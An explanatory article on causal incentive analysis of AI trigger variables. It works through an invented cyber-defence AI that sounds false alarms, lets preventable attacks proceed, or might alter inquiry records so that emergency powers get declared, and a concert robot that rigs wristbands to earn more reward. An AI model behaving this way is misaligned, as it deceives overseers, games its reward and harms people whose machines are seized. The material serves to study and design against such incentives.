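# Causal incentive analysis of an AI's control over trigger variables

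## How a causal diagram shows what an AI has reason to control

A trigger variable is a condition whose value changes what an AI system may do or how its designers score it. For example, a defensive AI might gain wider powers once an officer declares an emergency. Other trigger variables are whether someone has pressed a stop button and, for an AI rewarded only for unread answers, whether anyone has read its answer. Designers use such conditions because the right behaviour in exceptional times differs from the right behaviour in ordinary ones. They create a problem when the AI does better under one value of the variable than another and can also affect which value it takes. If an AI scores higher in an emergency, and an officer relies on its reports to decide whether there is one, the AI has a reason to exaggerate the threat or, worse, to let it grow.

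Causal incentive analysis can identify what an AI has reason to control before anyone trains it. The analyst draws a diagram of the causes and effects around the AI, marks the AI's decision and its score, and finds the variables on the causal paths from one to the other. The method comes from decision analysis, where people used influence diagrams to make better choices. AI researchers adapted it to predict what an optimiser will do. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) set out an early version for single actions, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave the definitions and tests on which most later work builds. The analyst doesn't need to know how the AI works internally, but must assume that it is clever enough to do whatever raises its score.

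### Diagrams and the models behind them

A causal influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what the agent tries to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow between two nodes means that the first directly affects the second. Arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what the agent knows when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

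*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The format affects attendance, and both affect the students' test scores, which are what the lecturer cares about. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot know about it in advance. The lecturer knows the reviews of a recent paper, but these do not affect the scores.

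```
lecture format  → attendance → test score
lecture format  → test score
student illness → attendance
paper reviews   → lecture format   (information link)
```

The graph shows which variables affect which, but not how or how much. A structural causal influence model adds this information. It gives every node except the decision a function that sets the node's value from the nodes that point to it and a random input of its own. It also gives the random inputs a probability distribution, under which they are independent of one another. These inputs are the only source of chance in the model. The agent supplies the decision node's function, called its policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do based on what it observes. A policy is optimal if it maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes.

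We can turn the lecture into such a model with some invented numbers. In an ordinary week, 80 per cent of the students come if the lecture is in the hall, and 60 per cent log in if it is online. In a flu week, which has probability 0.2, only 40 per cent come to the hall, while online attendance stays at 60 per cent. The average test score is 40 points, plus half a point for each percentage point of attendance, minus 5 points if the lecture is online. A lecture in the hall therefore yields 80 points in an ordinary week and 60 in a flu week, or 76 in expectation. An online lecture yields 65 in either week, so the optimal policy is to teach in the hall.

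### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes, and the effects follow the arrows. It is written $do(X = x)$, and $U_x$ is the resulting score. If a dean forced attendance to 100 per cent, the score in the hall would be 90. The students would have just as much flu as before, because effects only run forward along the arrows.

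A nested counterfactual sets a variable to the value it would have had under a different decision. For example, $A_{online}$ is the attendance that an online lecture would have drawn, and $U_{A_{online}}$ is the test score when the lecture takes place in the hall but exactly as many students attend as would have attended online. With the numbers above, that score is 40 + 30 = 70 points. The 5-point penalty does not apply, because the lecture is in the hall.

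This splits the effect of the lecturer's choice into separate paths. Teaching in the hall yields 11 more points than teaching online. Six of those points come through attendance (76 against 70) and five come from the format itself (70 against 65).

Nobody can observe this mixed world, in which the lecture is held in the hall but attendance is what it would be if the lecture were online. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that estimating such nested counterfactuals from data requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. This is no obstacle for an analyst who has written down the model, but it becomes one when designers want to reward a real AI according to a nested counterfactual.

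### The instrumental control incentive

A variable $X$ carries an instrumental control incentive when the agent's decision can change its expected score by way of $X$. In the formal definition of Everitt and colleagues, the incentive is present in a given situation, meaning a given set of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$, if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

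for some alternative decision $d$. On the right is the expected score when the agent simply follows its policy. On the left, everything follows the policy except $X$, which takes the value that $d$ would have given it. Attendance passes: 70 is not 76. Illness fails, since the format of a lecture has no effect on who has flu, and "illness as it would have been online" is just illness.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They treat the agent as having two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the score, $X$ carries the incentive.

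The sign in the formula is "not equal", so the score may go up as well as down when $X$ takes its alternative value. Suppose online lectures drew larger crowds but taught them much worse. The lecturer would still choose the hall, and attendance would suffer. Attendance would still carry a control incentive, because the choice affects the score through it. A control incentive on a trigger variable therefore means that the AI's effect on the trigger affects what the AI stands to gain or lose. It doesn't necessarily mean that the AI will push the trigger in the direction its designers fear.

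The graphical test is very simple. A diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through $X$:

$$D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$$

(The path may also end at $X$, if $X$ is itself a utility node.)

If no path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node, the agent has no incentive to control $X$. To prove this, note that either the decision cannot reach $X$ or $X$ cannot reach any utility node. If the decision cannot reach $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent does, so imposing the value it would have had under $d$ changes nothing. If $X$ cannot reach a utility node, then changing $X$ does not affect the score. In both cases $U_{X_d} = U$ for every draw of the random inputs, so the two expectations are equal.

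To prove the converse, Carey builds a model on any graph that has the path. The decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a score of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, every later node on the path would also be 0 and the score would fall to 0, so there is an incentive to control $X$.

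For a trigger variable, the relevant path is decision → trigger → score, and an engineer could cut it in two places. Removing the arrow into the trigger prevents anything the AI reports or does from influencing the officer who declares the emergency. If the engineer removes the arrow out of the trigger instead, the declaration no longer changes what the AI may do or how it scores, so the condition is no longer a trigger. Designers usually want to keep both arrows, because an officer should hear the AI's warnings and an emergency should unlock emergency powers, so they have to change what the score counts instead.

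*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proves that a graph allows an intention to influence a variable under exactly the same condition as a control incentive. Roughly, the paper says that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends the payout, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were certain to pay anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were doomed anyway. This definition also suggests a way to check an AI's intentions from its behaviour. If an AI would stop inflating its reports once the emergency was certain to be declared anyway, it was inflating them to get the emergency declared.

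### Wanting control, wanting information, and responding

Value of control is an older concept that is easy to confuse with a control incentive. A variable has value of control if the agent would gain by setting it, even if it has no way to do so. The lecturer would gain by abolishing flu, which would raise the expected score from 76 to 80. Illness therefore has a value of control of 4 points, but it carries no control incentive because the lecturer can't affect it. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately but usually can't make that happen. A list of everything an AI would gain by controlling therefore overstates what shapes its behaviour, so an analysis of a trigger must also check whether the AI can influence it.

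Value of information is the gain from observing a variable before deciding. A lecturer who knew in advance which weeks were flu weeks would teach online in those weeks and score 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 65 = 77, so knowing about illness is worth 1 point. The paper reviews, which the lecturer already sees, are worth nothing because they add no information about the test once the format and the lecturer's other observations are given. The reviews are "d-separated" from the utility, which anyone can check from the arrows alone. Everitt and colleagues call such an information link nonrequisite, and there is always an optimal policy that ignores it.

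A variable $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on $X$, with the policy held fixed, would change the decision. In a single-decision graph, the test for a response incentive is whether a directed path from $X$ to the decision remains after all the useless information links are deleted. If no path remains, some optimal policy ignores the useless observations, and under that policy no change to $X$ can affect the decision.

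In the lecture example, illness has no response incentive because the lecturer gets no information about it. If the campus doctor sent the lecturer a reliable note, illness would have one, because the lecturer would go online whenever the doctor reported flu. A variable can therefore have a response incentive even if the decision-maker doesn't observe it directly. In a second example from Everitt and colleagues, a university's model predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The model isn't given their race, but race affects which school they attended, and the school is informative about grades. Race therefore has a possible response incentive. Gender has none, even though it is an input to the model, because it carries no information about grades in this example. The paper's remedy is to remove the model's access to the high school.

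Designers often want an AI to have a response incentive on a trigger variable, though in fairness work such an incentive is usually a warning sign. An AI should stop when someone presses the stop button, and it should use emergency powers only when an officer has declared an emergency. The designers therefore want a response incentive on the trigger without a control incentive on it. The graph can show whether the AI has reason to respond at all, but not whether it responds appropriately.

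In a diagram with a single decision, no variable can have both a control incentive and a response incentive. A control incentive needs a path from the decision to the trigger, and a response incentive needs a path from the trigger to the decision. Together they would form a loop, which causal diagrams don't allow. An AI that first influences a trigger and then responds to it makes at least two decisions, so the tests above, which are proved for a single decision, don't directly apply.

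### Later decisions

The usual way to apply the single-decision test to a diagram with several decisions is to fix the policy for all but one. A decision with a fixed policy can be treated as an ordinary node whose value is a function of its inputs. For example, an AI might report today and act tomorrow. If tomorrow's policy is fixed as "use the wider powers if the officer has declared an emergency", the path runs from report to declaration to action to score, and the declaration may carry a control incentive for today's report. If the policy is instead "never use the wider powers", today's report can't raise the score by that path, even if the diagram still shows the arrows.

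The incentive at one decision depends on the policy at the others. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on the digits 9 and 9. The second digit carries a control incentive if the agent has set the first to 9, but not if it has set the first to 8, because the lock will then stay shut whatever the second digit is. Carey therefore distinguishes four claims: that an incentive is present under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, under every policy, or under at least one policy. An analyst can rule out an incentive in all four senses by turning all the other decisions into ordinary nodes and checking that there is still no path.

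*MONA* (2025) applies this test to a method that trains an agent to optimise one step at a time, with an overseer's approval standing in for the long-run consequences. When an ordinary reinforcement learning agent takes an action, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from that step onward. A MONA agent has one only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. If a trigger appeared only in later states, the MONA agent would have no control incentive to set it up in advance, though it could have one if the approval itself depended on the trigger.

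Holding the other policies fixed ignores the fact that real policies adapt. An officer who finds that an AI inflates its reports will start to discount them, which changes the AI's reason to inflate them. The alternative is to treat the AI's whole policy as one decision. Everitt and colleagues, in their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that this works only with a single agent and doesn't show which of the agent's decisions the incentive belongs to.

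Progress on tests for several decisions has mostly concerned the value of information. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a complete test for agents that forget nothing they still need. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives partial results for agents that do forget such things. The modelling languages have developed faster. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes diagrams in which several agents decide strategically, as the AI and the officer would, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends structural causal influence models to decisions that recur over time. None of these papers gives a complete graphical test for control or response incentives across several decisions.

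### What a graph admits and what a model has

A model *has* an incentive if its particular functions and probabilities satisfy the definition. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model with those arrows has it. The lecture graph admits a control incentive on attendance, and the model with the numbers above has one. If the arrows stayed the same but attendance added nothing to the test score, the model would no longer have the incentive, though the graph would still admit it.

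If the graph has no path, there is therefore no incentive, whatever the functions and probabilities, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Carey says it is still an open question how often a possible incentive is an actual one, and suggests that a proof might follow the known result that variables a graph leaves connected are statistically dependent in almost every model.

The graphical test will flag nearly all of the troublesome trigger variables. A trigger by definition changes what the AI may do or how it scores, so the diagram usually has an arrow out of it. If the AI can influence the trigger at all, the path is complete. Whether the AI actually gains, in which direction and by how much, depends on the numbers. For example, the six points that run through attendance were calculated from the functions and could not have been found from the arrows alone.

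An AI with no control incentive over a variable has nothing to gain through that variable, but it may still change the variable as a side effect of something else it does. Carey uses a separate concept, the impact incentive, to cover influence of either kind, whether it is a means to a gain or a side effect.

This analysis assumes that the diagram is correct, which a good fit to the data does not guarantee. Everitt and colleagues show that two diagrams can predict the same joint distribution of outcomes under every policy and still differ in their incentives. For example, suppose an alarm sounds exactly when an AI files a report, and guards come because of the alarm. A diagram in which the report summons the guards directly and the alarm is only a by-product fits every record of events equally well. In that diagram the alarm has no path to the score, so the test wrongly shows that the AI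 has no reason to control it. Designers do know some of the arrows, because they choose what the AI observes and what determines its score.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams struggle with causal relationships that change over time. A trigger causes such a change by replacing one set of rules with another, so the analyst has to write both sets into the functions. For instance, an order to use force might take effect only if the officer has declared an emergency.

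Whether a diagram shows a control incentive also depends on what it counts as the agent. Carey considers a program that learns to estimate the reward of each available action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole program and its utility is the real reward, the future state of the world lies on the path from action to reward, so it admits a control incentive. If instead the agent is only the part that picks the action and its utility is the estimate, the effect on the future state is a side effect with no incentive. Because the program is the same in both cases, any harm it does to the future state may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

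*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the method descriptive, meaning that it starts from a given causal graph and derives what the agent has an incentive to do. To remove a control incentive on a trigger, someone has to change the system or its score so that the new graph, or the new numbers, accurately describe the system.

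## A declared emergency that unlocks wider powers

The US military can already relax one of its controls on automated weapons when officials decide that the need is urgent. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can pick and attack targets on their own once someone has switched them on. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct these reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The directive's glossary doesn't define "urgent military need".

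One exemption also depends on the kind of threat. A weapon that defends a base or a crewed vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks" needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and it targets equipment rather than people. The 2023 text also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and an analyst told the trade publication Breaking Defense that this made armed robots easier to develop.

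Both rules remove a review that comes before a weapon enters service, but they don't loosen the limits on a weapon already in operation. Humans make the case that the condition holds, but software increasingly supplies their picture of the threat. *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike now counts as a weapon system. An officer who used such software to judge the urgency of a threat would be relying on the same system that an emergency rule would exempt from review. The rules may also change. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

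### The emergency model

The following example is invented, and so are its numbers. An AI defends a country's computer networks, and an officer decides whether to declare an emergency. Each day goes like this:

1. There is an attack with probability 0.1. The AI can see whether there is one.
2. The AI reports either calm or alarm to the officer.
3. The officer decides whether to declare an emergency. After an alarm, the officer declares one with probability 0.9, whether or not there is an attack. After a report of calm, the officer still has other sources, and declares an emergency with probability 0.5 if there is an attack and never if there isn't.
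4. The AI uses either narrow powers, such as monitoring traffic, or wide powers, such as searching and disconnecting private machines without asking their owners. If it uses wide powers without a declared emergency, it loses 20 points.

The AI's score for the day depends on its powers, the attack and the declaration:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow powers | 10 | 2 |
| Wide powers in a declared emergency | 12 | 9 |
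| Wide powers without a declaration | −8 | −11 |

Wide powers help a great deal against an attack. They also make ordinary work a little easier, so they score 12 rather than 10 on a quiet day.

The designers value everything the score measures, but they also lose 8 points whenever the officer declares an emergency when there is no attack, because people then needlessly lose access to their machines. The AI's score leaves this loss out. The loss is spread in small amounts across many people, and the designers have no good way to measure it.

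```
attack       → report        (information link)
attack       → declaration
report       → declaration
attack       → powers        (information link)
declaration  → powers        (information link)
attack       → score
declaration  → score
powers       → score
```

### Why the AI always sounds the alarm

It is easiest to start with the last decision. After a declaration, wide powers beat narrow ones by 2 points on a quiet day and by 7 points in an attack. Without a declaration, they do worse by 18 and 13 points. The AI therefore uses wide powers when the officer has declared an emergency and at no other time, as the designers want. (Any penalty above 7 points would have been enough for this.)

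With that policy fixed, the report is a single decision, and its expected scores are:

| | Alarm | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.8 | 10 |
| Attack | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5 |

The alarm scores more in both rows, so the AI sounds it every day.

The declaration carries an instrumental control incentive under the definition of Everitt and colleagues. On a quiet day the AI expects 11.8 points from sounding the alarm. It would get 10 if it sounded the alarm but the officer responded as if it had reported calm. The 1.8-point difference comes entirely through the declaration, because the AI earns nothing for the report itself. In an attack, the same comparison gives 8.3 against 5.5. The control incentive is useful to the designers in this case, since it is the AI's only reason to warn the officer of a real attack.

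With these numbers, the AI's best report is the same whether or not there is an attack, so the report has no response incentive on the attack and the officer learns nothing about the attack from the report. The diagram does admit a response incentive, because the AI sees the attack and the attack affects the AI's score.

An auditor could easily miss the problem, because the AI always obeys the rule about wide powers. Over a hundred days with ten attacks, an honest AI would lead to about 9 declared emergencies, all of them real. The AI that always sounds the alarm leads to about 90, of which 81 are false. It uses wide powers on each of those 90 days with the officer's authority.

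| The AI's reports | AI's expected score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9.83 | 9.83 |
| None (officer relies on other sources) | 9.55 | 9.55 |
| Constant alarm | 11.45 | 4.97 |

These figures assume that the officer keeps believing the AI, but a real officer would probably notice the exaggeration. For the designers, a declaration gains 7 points if there is an attack and loses 6 if there isn't (12 − 8 = 4, instead of 10). An officer with no other evidence should therefore declare an emergency only if the probability of an attack is above 6/13, or about 46 per cent. When the AI sounds the alarm every day, an alarm leaves that probability at 10 per cent. The officer then does better to ignore the alarms, which brings the designers back up to 9.55 points. The AI no longer gains anything by exaggerating, but the officer also ignores its true warnings.

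### The wanted response creates the unwanted incentive

What the AI gains from an alarm is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{gain from alarm} = \big(\text{rise in the probability of a declaration}\big) \times \big(\text{wide score} - \text{narrow score}\big)$$

On a quiet day this is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and in an attack it is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8.

The second number also measures the AI's incentive to use wide powers after a declaration. The AI has a reason to use them in an emergency, as the designers intended, only if they score more than narrow powers. That same advantage gives it a reason to bring about a declaration, provided that its report can make one more likely. The AI can have both incentives because it makes one decision before the declaration and another after it.

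The AI's incentive to control the declaration depends on its policy for the last step. An AI that never used wide powers would have no such incentive, but the designers would have given up emergency powers altogether and would get only 9.2 even with honest reports. An AI that used wide powers every day regardless of the rules would have an even stronger incentive to get an emergency declared, because the declaration would spare it the 20-point penalty. On a quiet day, it would get 10 points if it raised an alarm and −8 if it reported calm.

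The designers might try to break the connection only when there is no attack, by taking at least 2 points off the score for wide powers in that case. A false alarm would then gain the AI nothing, and it would still have an incentive to get wide powers in a real attack. However, computing the score would require knowing whether there was an attack, which is what the officer was trying to find out.

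Governments offer some evidence on how people behave under similar rules. About nine in ten constitutions set out how a government can declare a state of emergency and what powers it then gains. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2021) scores constitutions on two scales that roughly match the two numbers in the formula: how easily the executive can get an emergency declared, and how much power it gains from one. Bjørnskov and Voigt's earlier work found that governments declare more emergencies where it is easier to do so, at least after natural disasters. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, 99 governments declared one, and the 2021 paper concludes that political self-interest explains much of the difference between governments that did and those that didn't. This fits the model, though there is clearer evidence that ease matters than that the size of the gain does. Many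 governments also break the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classifies 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, and *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) reports that unlawful behaviour during the pandemic was more likely where the emergency provisions were more permissive. But real threats and public opinion matter too. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2020) studied 79 countries and found that terrorist incidents made a declaration more likely and election years made one less likely.

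### Keeping the declaration out of the AI's reach

With a good remedy, the AI would still warn truthfully, prevent attacks when it can, and use its powers properly once an officer has declared a real emergency. The designers can cut the causal path either where the report affects the declaration or where the declaration affects the score.

The officer makes the first cut by ignoring the AI and relying on other sources. The designers then lose 0.28 points a day compared with honest reports (9.55 against 9.83). This loss is the product of the probability of an attack (0.1), the extra chance of a declaration that a true alarm would have brought (0.4), and the value of wide powers in an attack (7). The designers would lose 4.86 points if the officer believed an AI that always sounds the alarm, so ignoring the AI is sensible with these numbers.

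Ignoring the AI becomes less sensible as the officer comes to depend on it. If the officer had no other way to detect an attack, ignoring the AI would lose 0.63 points a day instead of 0.28. If an attack met with narrow powers scored −60 instead of 2, the loss would be 2.76 points a day, even with the officer's other sources. People would most want such an AI for attacks that are too fast or too subtle for a human to notice, and those are also the attacks for which ignoring it would do the most damage.

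Partial scepticism doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose the officer investigates each alarm, so that a false one leads to a declaration with probability 0.2 instead of 0.9. The AI still gains 0.4 points from a false alarm and faces no penalty, so it still sounds one every quiet day. If true alarms work as well as before, the designers should listen to this constant alarm only if false alarms fool the officer no more than about 5 per cent of the time. Above that rate, they lose more points from false emergencies than the 0.28 they gain from true warnings, and would do better to ignore the alarm.

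### Changing what the AI gains

The second cut lets the officer keep listening to the AI, but the designers change the AI's objective so that it gets no credit for gains that come from its report's effect on the declaration. One way to do this is with a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through a chosen variable. If the cut succeeds, an exaggerated report and a true one score the same, so the AI has no reason to prefer either. Any reward for accuracy, however small, would then be enough to make it honest.

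A cruder way to make the same cut is to give the two jobs to different AIs. One reports to the officer and gets no reward from wide powers, while the other uses the powers and has no influence on the report. This works in the diagram as long as the two have separate objectives. If they were copies of one model with their joint score as the objective, the path from report to score would remain.

The designers could also leave the path unchanged and rely entirely on an accuracy reward. Suppose an independent inquiry later establishes whether there was an attack, and the AI earns $a$ points if its report was correct. On a quiet day, a report of calm scores $10 + a$ and an alarm scores 11.8, so the AI tells the truth if $a$ is more than 1.8. In an attack, the truthful report already scored higher. With a large enough reward, the AI's report now has a response incentive on the attack.

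The threshold of 1.8 is 0.9 × 2, so it rises with the value of wide powers on a quiet day. If wide powers scored 6 points more than narrow ones, the accuracy reward would have to exceed 5.4. The designers may not know how much the AI stands to gain, and the gain may vary. Suppose it is usually 2 points but 7 on one quiet day in a hundred, and the designers set the accuracy reward at 5, well above the usual threshold. The AI then tells the truth on ninety-nine quiet days but lies on the other, when the lie is worth 6.3 points. By then, the officer may have come to trust it because of its good record.

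Mistakes by the inquiry raise the threshold further. If it gets the facts wrong one time in ten, a truthful report earns the reward 90 per cent of the time and a lie 10 per cent of the time, so the reward must exceed 1.8 / 0.8 = 2.25. An accuracy reward also gives the AI a reason to influence the inquiry. An AI that can search and disconnect other people's machines may be well placed to do that, for instance by altering the records investigators rely on.

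In principle, the designers would do better to deduct the full 8 points from the AI's score for every false emergency. The score would then equal the designers' own value, so the AI would raise a false alarm only if they were better off too. A false alarm would earn the AI 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 points instead of 11.8, and it would report honestly without any accuracy reward. But the designers would have to measure the harm that they couldn't measure when they wrote the score, and find out afterwards which emergencies were real.

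### An attack that the AI could have prevented

Besides exaggerating, the AI could get an emergency declared by leaving a real attack alone. Suppose that when the AI sees an attack, it can patch the weakness the attackers are using. Patching takes 0.5 points off the AI's score and ends the attack, and the day then looks to the officer like any other quiet day. If the AI were free to exaggerate, it would patch the weakness and sound the alarm anyway, for 11.8 − 0.5 = 11.3 points. To separate prevention from exaggeration, assume that an accuracy reward above 1.8 keeps the AI's reports honest, and that "calm" is an accurate report after a patch. The AI then earns the accuracy reward whether it patches and reports calm or leaves the attack alone and sounds the alarm, so the reward doesn't affect which it chooses.

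Patching scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and leaving the attack alone scores 8.3, so the AI patches, and the value to the designers rises from 9.83 to 9.95.

This result depends on the score $w$ that the AI gets for fighting an attack with wide powers, which has been 9 so far. The AI expects $0.9w + 0.2$ points if it leaves the attack alone, which is more than 9.5 when $w$ is above about 10.3. Designers could easily set $w$ that high by accident. Suppose they raise it to 11 to encourage a vigorous defence, although a repelled attack is still worth only 9 to them. The AI now expects 10.1 points if it leaves the attack alone, so it lets the attack go ahead, warns the officer truthfully and fights with wide powers once the officer has declared an emergency. The designers then expect 8.3 points instead of 9.5.

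An accuracy reward can't prevent this, because the alarm is true. Investigators will find that there was an attack, that the AI reported it and that the officer was right to declare an emergency. They will discover the problem only if they also ask whether the AI could have stopped the attack earlier.

Ignoring the AI's reports helps, but the AI can still influence the declaration through the attack itself, which the officer's other sources detect half the time. The AI then expects $0.5w + 1$ points if it leaves the attack alone, so it prefers to patch unless $w$ exceeds 17. To remove the incentive altogether, the officer would have to stop reacting to attacks.

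Government responses to disasters offer a weak hint of something similar. Bjørnskov and Voigt cite their earlier finding that natural disasters kill more people in countries whose constitutions grant the executive more emergency powers, after controlling for how many people each disaster affects. They suspect that executives use the powers for their own advantage. Alternatively, countries that are bad at protecting people from disasters may tend to have such constitutions. Either way, the finding doesn't show that any government let a disaster happen.

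The designers could offer the AI a bonus for each attack it prevents. With $w$ at 11, the bonus would have to exceed 0.6 points to make patching worthwhile. But a day with a prevented attack looks just like a quiet day, so unless someone can verify the attack, the AI could also patch needlessly on quiet days and claim the bonus. Doing so is worthwhile once the bonus exceeds the 0.5 points lost on each patch, so any bonus large enough to encourage real prevention also encourages fake prevention. The designers would lose an average of 0.45 points a day to needless patches, but they lose only 0.12 to the attacks that the AI lets through. Without a way to verify prevented attacks, they do better to lower $w$ again, so that the AI never gains more from fighting an attack than from preventing it.

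## A concert robot and its wristbands: rewards tied to a counterfactual event

Designers can change what an AI gains from a trigger by tying its reward to a related event that it can't influence. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try this on a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert. The example is simple enough for them to prove what the robot does under each version of its reward.

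### Why everyone gets a wristband

The robot stands at the entrance of a venue that sells alcohol. Half of the guests are under 18. The robot can see only whether a guest looks adult, which is an accurate guide two times in three. It can give the guest an "18 and over" wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID, which shows whether the guest is an adult. If the robot doesn't ask, there is a 1 per cent chance that a human checks the guest's ID afterwards. The human corrects any mistake and fines the robot for it. Later the same robot works at the bar, where it chooses whether to serve the guest.

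For its work at the door, the robot's reward is

$$R_a = -I_p - I_i$$

where $I_p$ is 1 if a human fined the robot and $I_i$ is 1 if the robot asked for ID, which guests find a nuisance. For its work at the bar, the reward is

$$R_d = I_d\,(2I_w - 1)$$

where $I_d$ is 1 if the guest gets a drink and $I_w$ is 1 if the guest has a wristband. Serving someone with a wristband therefore earns a point, and serving someone without one loses a point.

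Each reward works well by itself. A robot that maximises only $R_a$ gives wristbands to the guests who look adult. It never asks for ID, because asking loses it a full point, while trusting an adult appearance loses it 1/300 of a point on average (a 1/3 chance of being wrong times a 1/100 chance of a check). A robot that maximises only $R_d$ serves exactly the guests who have wristbands.

When the robot maximises the sum of the two, it gives everyone a wristband. A human then catches one guest in 200, and the robot sells a drink to each of the others, for a total of 199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99 points per guest. If the robot judged by looks, half of the guests would end up with wristbands and drinks, and the fines would average 1/300 per guest, for a total of 149/300, or about 0.50 points.

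A bigger fine is a poor remedy because humans check so few guests. With these numbers, the fine would have to be about 250 times the reward for a drink before the robot stopped giving wristbands to guests who look too young and asked them all for ID instead.

### Riggable and unriggable events

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if the agent can't change its expected probability. In symbols, $X$ is unriggable if

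$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = I_X^{\pi'}(h)$$

for every history $h$ and every pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. A history is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and $I_X^{\pi}(h)$ is the probability of $X$ if the agent follows $\pi$ from there.

The wristband is riggable because the robot can make its probability as low as 0.5 per cent by refusing everyone, or as high as 99.5 per cent by refusing no one. The robot can learn more about the guest's age by asking for ID but cannot change it, so the age is unriggable.

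A small increase in an AI's abilities can make an event riggable. Armstrong's post *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018) describes a bot that earns reward for admitting forum users who know a password. If the bot can only ask for the password, it has to find out which users know it. If it can send any message, it earns the most reward by telling everyone the password and then admitting them.

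### What would have happened under a default policy

Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual replaces the wristband in the reward with a new event $Y$: the guest would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID. "Always ask for ID" is the default policy, written $\pi_0$. This policy would work badly, since the robot would lose a point per guest, but the robot doesn't have to follow it. The reward calculation only uses $\pi_0$ to determine $Y$.

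The probability of $Y$ after a history $h$ is

$$I_Y(h) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h)\; P(X \mid s, \pi_0)$$

where $s$ is a possible starting state, here the guest's age. For each starting state, the designers work out how likely the event would have been under the default policy, and then weight the answers by how likely each state is given what the robot has seen. The robot's actions can bring it evidence about the starting state but can't change it, so $Y$ is unriggable.

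Under the default policy, an adult would always have got a wristband and a minor never would, so $I_Y$ is the probability that the guest is an adult. Serving a guest who looks adult earns about 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point, with or without a wristband, and serving one who looks too young loses about 1/3. Giving out more wristbands no longer increases the reward for serving drinks, so the robot has no reason to risk a fine by doing it. For a guest who looks adult, giving a wristband earns 100/300 of a point in total and refusing one earns 98/300. For a guest who looks too young, refusing earns nothing and giving loses 2/300. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot gives wristbands and drinks to every guest it believes is an adult and to no one else.

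However, the actual wristband no longer affects what the robot does. If a guest who looks too young comes to the bar wearing one, the robot still estimates the chance that the guest is an adult at about one in three, so it refuses the drink. That may be good judgement, but it means nobody can use wristbands to direct the robot. The paper offers another method because the policy counterfactual doesn't work if people want the event to give them control over the agent in the actual world. A stop button built with the policy counterfactual would stop an AI only if someone would have pressed it under the default policy.

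### Rewarding only the drinks that a human has checked

In the causal counterfactual, a drink counts only if a human checked the guest's ID. Let $Y_0$ be the event that the guest is an adult and a human checked, and $Y_1$ the event that the guest is a minor and a human checked. The robot's reward becomes

$$R_a + I_d I_{Y_0} - I_d I_{Y_1}$$

At the bar, the robot now decides whom to serve by wristband alone. A guest who has been checked by a human has a wristband if and only if they are an adult. A guest with a wristband is therefore either unchecked, so the drink doesn't count, or a checked adult, so serving earns a point. The robot loses nothing by serving and may gain, even if the guest looks fifteen. By the same reasoning, it refuses anyone without a wristband.

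The robot has no reason to hand out extra wristbands at the door. Its expected reward from the bar is the same whatever it does there, because the adults whom humans check end up with wristbands and the minors whom humans check end up without them. Its choice therefore depends only on the fines and the nuisance of asking for ID, so it judges age by appearance.

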